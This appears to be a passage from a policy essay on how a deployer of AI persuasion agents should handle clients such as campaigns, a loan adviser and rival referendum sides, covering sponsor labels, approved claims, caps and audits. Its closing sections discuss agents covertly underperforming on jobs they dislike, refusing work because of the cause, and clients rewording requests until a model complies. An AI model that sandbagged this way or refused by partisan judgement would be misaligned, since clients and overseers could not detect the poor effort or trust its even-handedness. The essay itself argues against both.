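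How responsibility is divided between the client and the deployer depends largely on how far the agent's authority went. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a human agent whose principal tells her to send a document overnight for up to $100. She may choose the courier, because she has implied authority to do whatever she reasonably understands the task to need. If she spends $150, she owes the extra $50.

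A candidate who tells an AI agent to win over undecided voters leaves far more of the job unspecified. If the agent promises a voter free bus travel, the voter can't sue to make the candidate provide it, and the agent can't compensate the candidate for the embarrassment. The contract should therefore list the promises the agent may make and specify who pays if it makes others.

Human agents also owe their principals loyalty, which is why Cedar had to give up its secret commission on the hotel sale. Riedl and Desai apply the same duty to shopping. A human agent would break it if her company had a deal with a seller and she therefore paid that seller $450 for an item on sale elsewhere for $425. The loan adviser has the same conflict of interest, but the furniture shop's agent doesn't.

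The law of agency protects outsiders too. If an agent makes a contract without revealing that she is acting for someone else, she is normally bound by it herself, so the other party can enforce it against her. That rule doesn't help with the fake residents, because nobody makes a contract with them. A neighbour who believed their stories about flooded basements would have no real resident to question and wouldn't know that a landowner had paid for the stories.

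### Three policies

The deployer could accept any client whose request is lawful. It could instead accept only clients who agree to conditions stricter than the law. Or it could refuse political persuasion, meaning any attempt to change a vote or an official decision, and sell only commercial work.

| Job | Serve any lawful client | Serve with conditions | Refuse political persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
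| Consultation reply | Accept | Accept | Decline, unless it exempts drafts that a person signs |
| Furniture shop | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Loan adviser | Accept, with the commission disclosed | Accept only if commission can't affect the advice | Accept, with the commission disclosed |
| Candidate's texts | Accept | Accept, but not in the candidate's voice | Decline |
| Fake residents | Decline in the EU; accept where no law forbids it | Decline | Decline |
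| Tram referendum | Accept both sides | Accept both if each knows about the other | Decline both |

All three policies accept the furniture shop, and in the EU all three turn the landowner away. They disagree about everything else.

A deployer that serves any lawful client doesn't have to judge anyone's cause, which is also the attraction of the cab-rank rule for barristers. But barristers have duties to the court as well, while this deployer would only have to obey the law. In California, the law might let it invent forty residents for the landowner.

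Refusing political work is simple to explain and treats both sides of the referendum alike, but it is badly matched to the harms. The deployer would turn away a signed letter that officials had asked for, but accept a loan adviser whose advice could cost people thousands of dollars. The policy also doesn't address hidden product promotion like that in the e-book experiment.

Deciding what counts as political is also hard. Suppose a gas company hires an agent to praise its water heaters the month regulators vote on whether to put fees on them. The messages might be ordinary advertising, or the company might be trying to stir up customers before the vote. The deployer would have to judge the client's purpose, which is the kind of decision a simple refusal was meant to avoid.

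The argument for conditions is that they address each complaint directly. For example, the deployer could withhold commission rates from the model that recommends loans, much as OpenAI says it withholds advertisers' bids from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. The comparison site might then lose interest, because lenders pay commission to get more customers. But conditions work only as well as they are enforced, and each can fail.

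### Naming the sponsor

A voter needs the sponsor's name to judge why she is hearing an argument. A sponsor can most easily hide its name by creating a group called something like Neighbours for Better Transport and having it sign the contract. The EU regulation requires the label to name whoever ultimately controls such a group, but the deployer depends largely on what the sponsor declares. The deployer must demand a correction only when a declaration is "manifestly erroneous", and a declaration naming a plausible front group wouldn't look like an error. The deployer could go further by asking who funds the group and refusing the job if it won't say.

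An agent might also leave out the sponsor's name, or mention it only once at the start of a twenty-text conversation. Instructing the model to include the name is a weak safeguard. Desai and Riedl argue that ordinary software design can restrain AI agents, arguably more strongly than legal penalties restrain people. The program that sends the texts could add the sponsor's name to the first message and again whenever the agent asks for a vote, and the agent would have no way to remove it.

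### No pretended conviction

Under this condition, the agent may say "the campaign believes the tram will pay for itself" but not "I believe the tram will pay for itself". A filter can catch "I believe" and obvious inventions such as "as a mother of two". It would probably miss "those of us who wait at that stop every morning", which makes an equally false claim about who the agent is. So someone has to read a sample of what the agent sends.

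The mayoral candidate has a harder problem, because she may sincerely hold the views the agent expresses for her. If she wrote and approved a statement about rents, the agent can quote it. But a voter who describes her own eviction and gets a sympathetic reply signed by the candidate will think the candidate read her story. The agent should therefore write as the campaign's assistant. If a voter asks whether it really supports the candidate, it should answer that it is software the campaign uses to argue for her.

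This condition may cost the client less than she fears, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders succeeded without sounding especially certain.

### Checkable claims

The deployer could require a source for every factual claim. Checking claims after the agent has made them would take too long. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive design produced 22 claims per conversation, so 10,000 conversations would contain 220,000 claims, and a person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 18,000 hours. The deployer could instead approve a list of 200 claims in advance, which would take about 17 hours at the same rate, and let the agent use only those.

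The agent could still mislead people using only the approved list. If the tram's supporters submit the one favourable forecast out of ten, every message that cites it will be accurate. The deployer could also ask clients for the strongest contrary evidence, and have the agent provide it when a voter asks what the other side says. Clients will resist this, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the evidence they hand over is the strongest.

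A fixed list also makes the agent less useful. If a voter asks whether the tram will stop near her clinic and the answer isn't on the list, the agent has to say it doesn't know. That is better than guessing, but the deployer will be under pressure to loosen the rule. Much of politics also can't be checked against any source. Whether a quieter street is worth a higher tax is a value judgement, and the condition can only stop the agent from presenting it as a fact.

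### Limits on volume

A cap on conversations per client addresses the complaint about political equality. Suppose the tram city has 100,000 voters and the deployer sells no client more than 20,000 conversations. A sponsor with five front groups could still reach everyone. The deployer can count the groups as one client if it finds out they have the same owner, but the sponsor could also hire five deployers. One company's cap can't replace a legal limit on campaign spending, and American courts have often struck down such limits.

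In the referendum, the deployer has an unusual advantage because it sees both sides' orders, so it could refuse to sell either side more conversations than the other has bought. But then the side with less money, or the one already ahead in the polls, could keep the agent out of the campaign by ordering nothing. A fixed cap for each side avoids that problem, though one side could still buy more conversations if the other can't afford to reach its cap.

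### Separating rival clients

A deployer that argues both sides of the referendum needs to keep the clients' plans separate. It can easily set up separate instructions and accounts, but separating what the agents learn is harder. If the deployer uses the supporters' conversations to train a system that predicts which replies persuade people, and then uses that system for the opponents, the supporters have paid to improve their rivals' agent. The deployer would need to train a separate system for each side or wait until the campaign is over to learn from it.

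Separation also doesn't correct a model that argues one side better than the other, as GPT-4o did on feminism. Before taking the job, the deployer should test the model on both sides of the tram question and show both clients the results.

The deployer has its own conflict of interest, because it profits if each side buys more on hearing that the other has. If 5,000 conversations for the tram cancel out 5,000 against it, both clients have paid without changing the result. Voters may have learned something, but only the deployer is certain to have gained. Its sales staff should therefore not use one side's order to win a larger one from the other, though telling both sides the same cap in advance does no harm.

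### Records open to audit

Each of these conditions depends on someone being able to check what happened. The EU regulation requires companies that sell political advertising services to record who the sponsor was, what it paid and where the money came from, and to keep those records for seven years. In the month before a vote, the companies must generally answer an authority's request within 48 hours. Journalists, researchers and rival campaigns can also ask, but they may have to wait a month for an answer, and the vote may be over by then.

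These rules suit adverts that many people see in the same form. The EU opened a pilot version of its public archive of online political adverts on 12 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. But an agent might hold 10,000 different conversations in a campaign. Publishing all of them would expose voters who had told it about their debts or illnesses, and auditors would learn very little from the opening text alone.

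A random sample is a better solution. Suppose 1% of the conversations contain a serious falsehood. An independent auditor who reads 300 of them, with voters' details removed, has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditor has to choose the sample, and the deployer has to store the messages where it can't alter them later. Otherwise the deployer could leave out the worst messages.

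Legal scholars disagree about how much monitoring can achieve. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may not work well for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl reply that software can make monitoring better than it is between people. For persuasion, Desai and Riedl seem right about the agent's words, since a deployer can store every text, but Kolt's doubt still applies to the agent's reasons. A log shows that the agent told one voter about taxes and another about noise, but it may not show why the agent chose those arguments.

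### Letting the agent decline

A volunteer can refuse to pass on a claim she knows is false, and the deployer could let its agent do the same. This would be useful when the approved list is wrong, or when a voter seems confused or distressed and the agent's instructions are to keep pushing. The deployer can't foresee all such cases when it writes the contract.

However, models refuse inconsistently, as the *Washington Post*'s tests of ChatGPT showed. A client who keeps rewording a request may eventually get the model to comply, so the deployer needs to record refusals and have a person review repeated attempts.

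It would be worse for an agent to hide its refusal by accepting the job and then arguing half-heartedly, with more caveats and weaker evidence than it would use for the other side. A client who is openly refused can go to another deployer, but a client can't easily detect a poor effort. The agent should either decline and say why, or do the work properly within the conditions.

### Whether declining makes the agent a partisan

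An agent can turn down some jobs on its own judgement without taking a side, as long as it would turn down the equivalent job from the other side. Suppose the tram's opponents ask it to say that the line will close a hospital, which is false, and it declines. If it would also refuse if the tram's supporters asked it to claim, falsely, that the line will save the hospital, it is still willing to argue either side on the same terms.

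A fair test of whether an agent is even-handed would give it matched pairs of requests that favour opposite sides and are equally well supported by evidence. Counting refusals isn't enough, because one side may ask for more false claims than the other. If each side requests 100 messages, and 5 of the supporters' and 20 of the opponents' contain false claims, an agent that declines every false claim will turn down four times as many messages from the opponents. They may call this bias, even though the agent applied the same rule to both sides.

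The case is different if the agent declines a job because of the cause. Suppose it will argue for the housing plan but never against it, because it judges that the city needs homes. It still gains nothing if the plan passes, but it is no longer outcome-indifferent, since it won't argue the other side on the same terms. It is doubtful that software can have convictions, but the effect on the plan's opponents is much the same as if it did, because only their rivals can hire the agent.

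An agent that argues only for claims it judges to be true could give a voter some information by agreeing to argue for one. But the voter must know how selective the agent is, and its judgement must follow the evidence rather than the politics of whoever trained it.

That last condition is the main difficulty. An agent's judgement comes largely from its developer's training, so one developer's opinions could determine which causes can hire a persuader across a whole market. This is a strong reason to let the agent judge only the methods, such as whether they involve lies, false identities or pressure on vulnerable people, and to leave the choice of causes to people at the deployer who can explain it publicly.

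Even a rule about method requires judgement, because two honest economists may disagree about whether it is misleading to say that rent control reduces building. The agent should decline only clear violations and pass doubtful cases to a person. The deployer also doesn't have to be neutral about everything. It may refuse to campaign for taking the vote away from a religious minority while accepting work for the minority's defenders. It has then taken a side, as a consultancy that works for only one party does, and it should say so openly.

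A campaign that loses its agent two days before the vote has little chance of finding another, so any refusal should come early. The deployer should have the agent read the full brief and the list of claims before anyone signs the contract. After that, the agent should stop only over something the client hid or changed.
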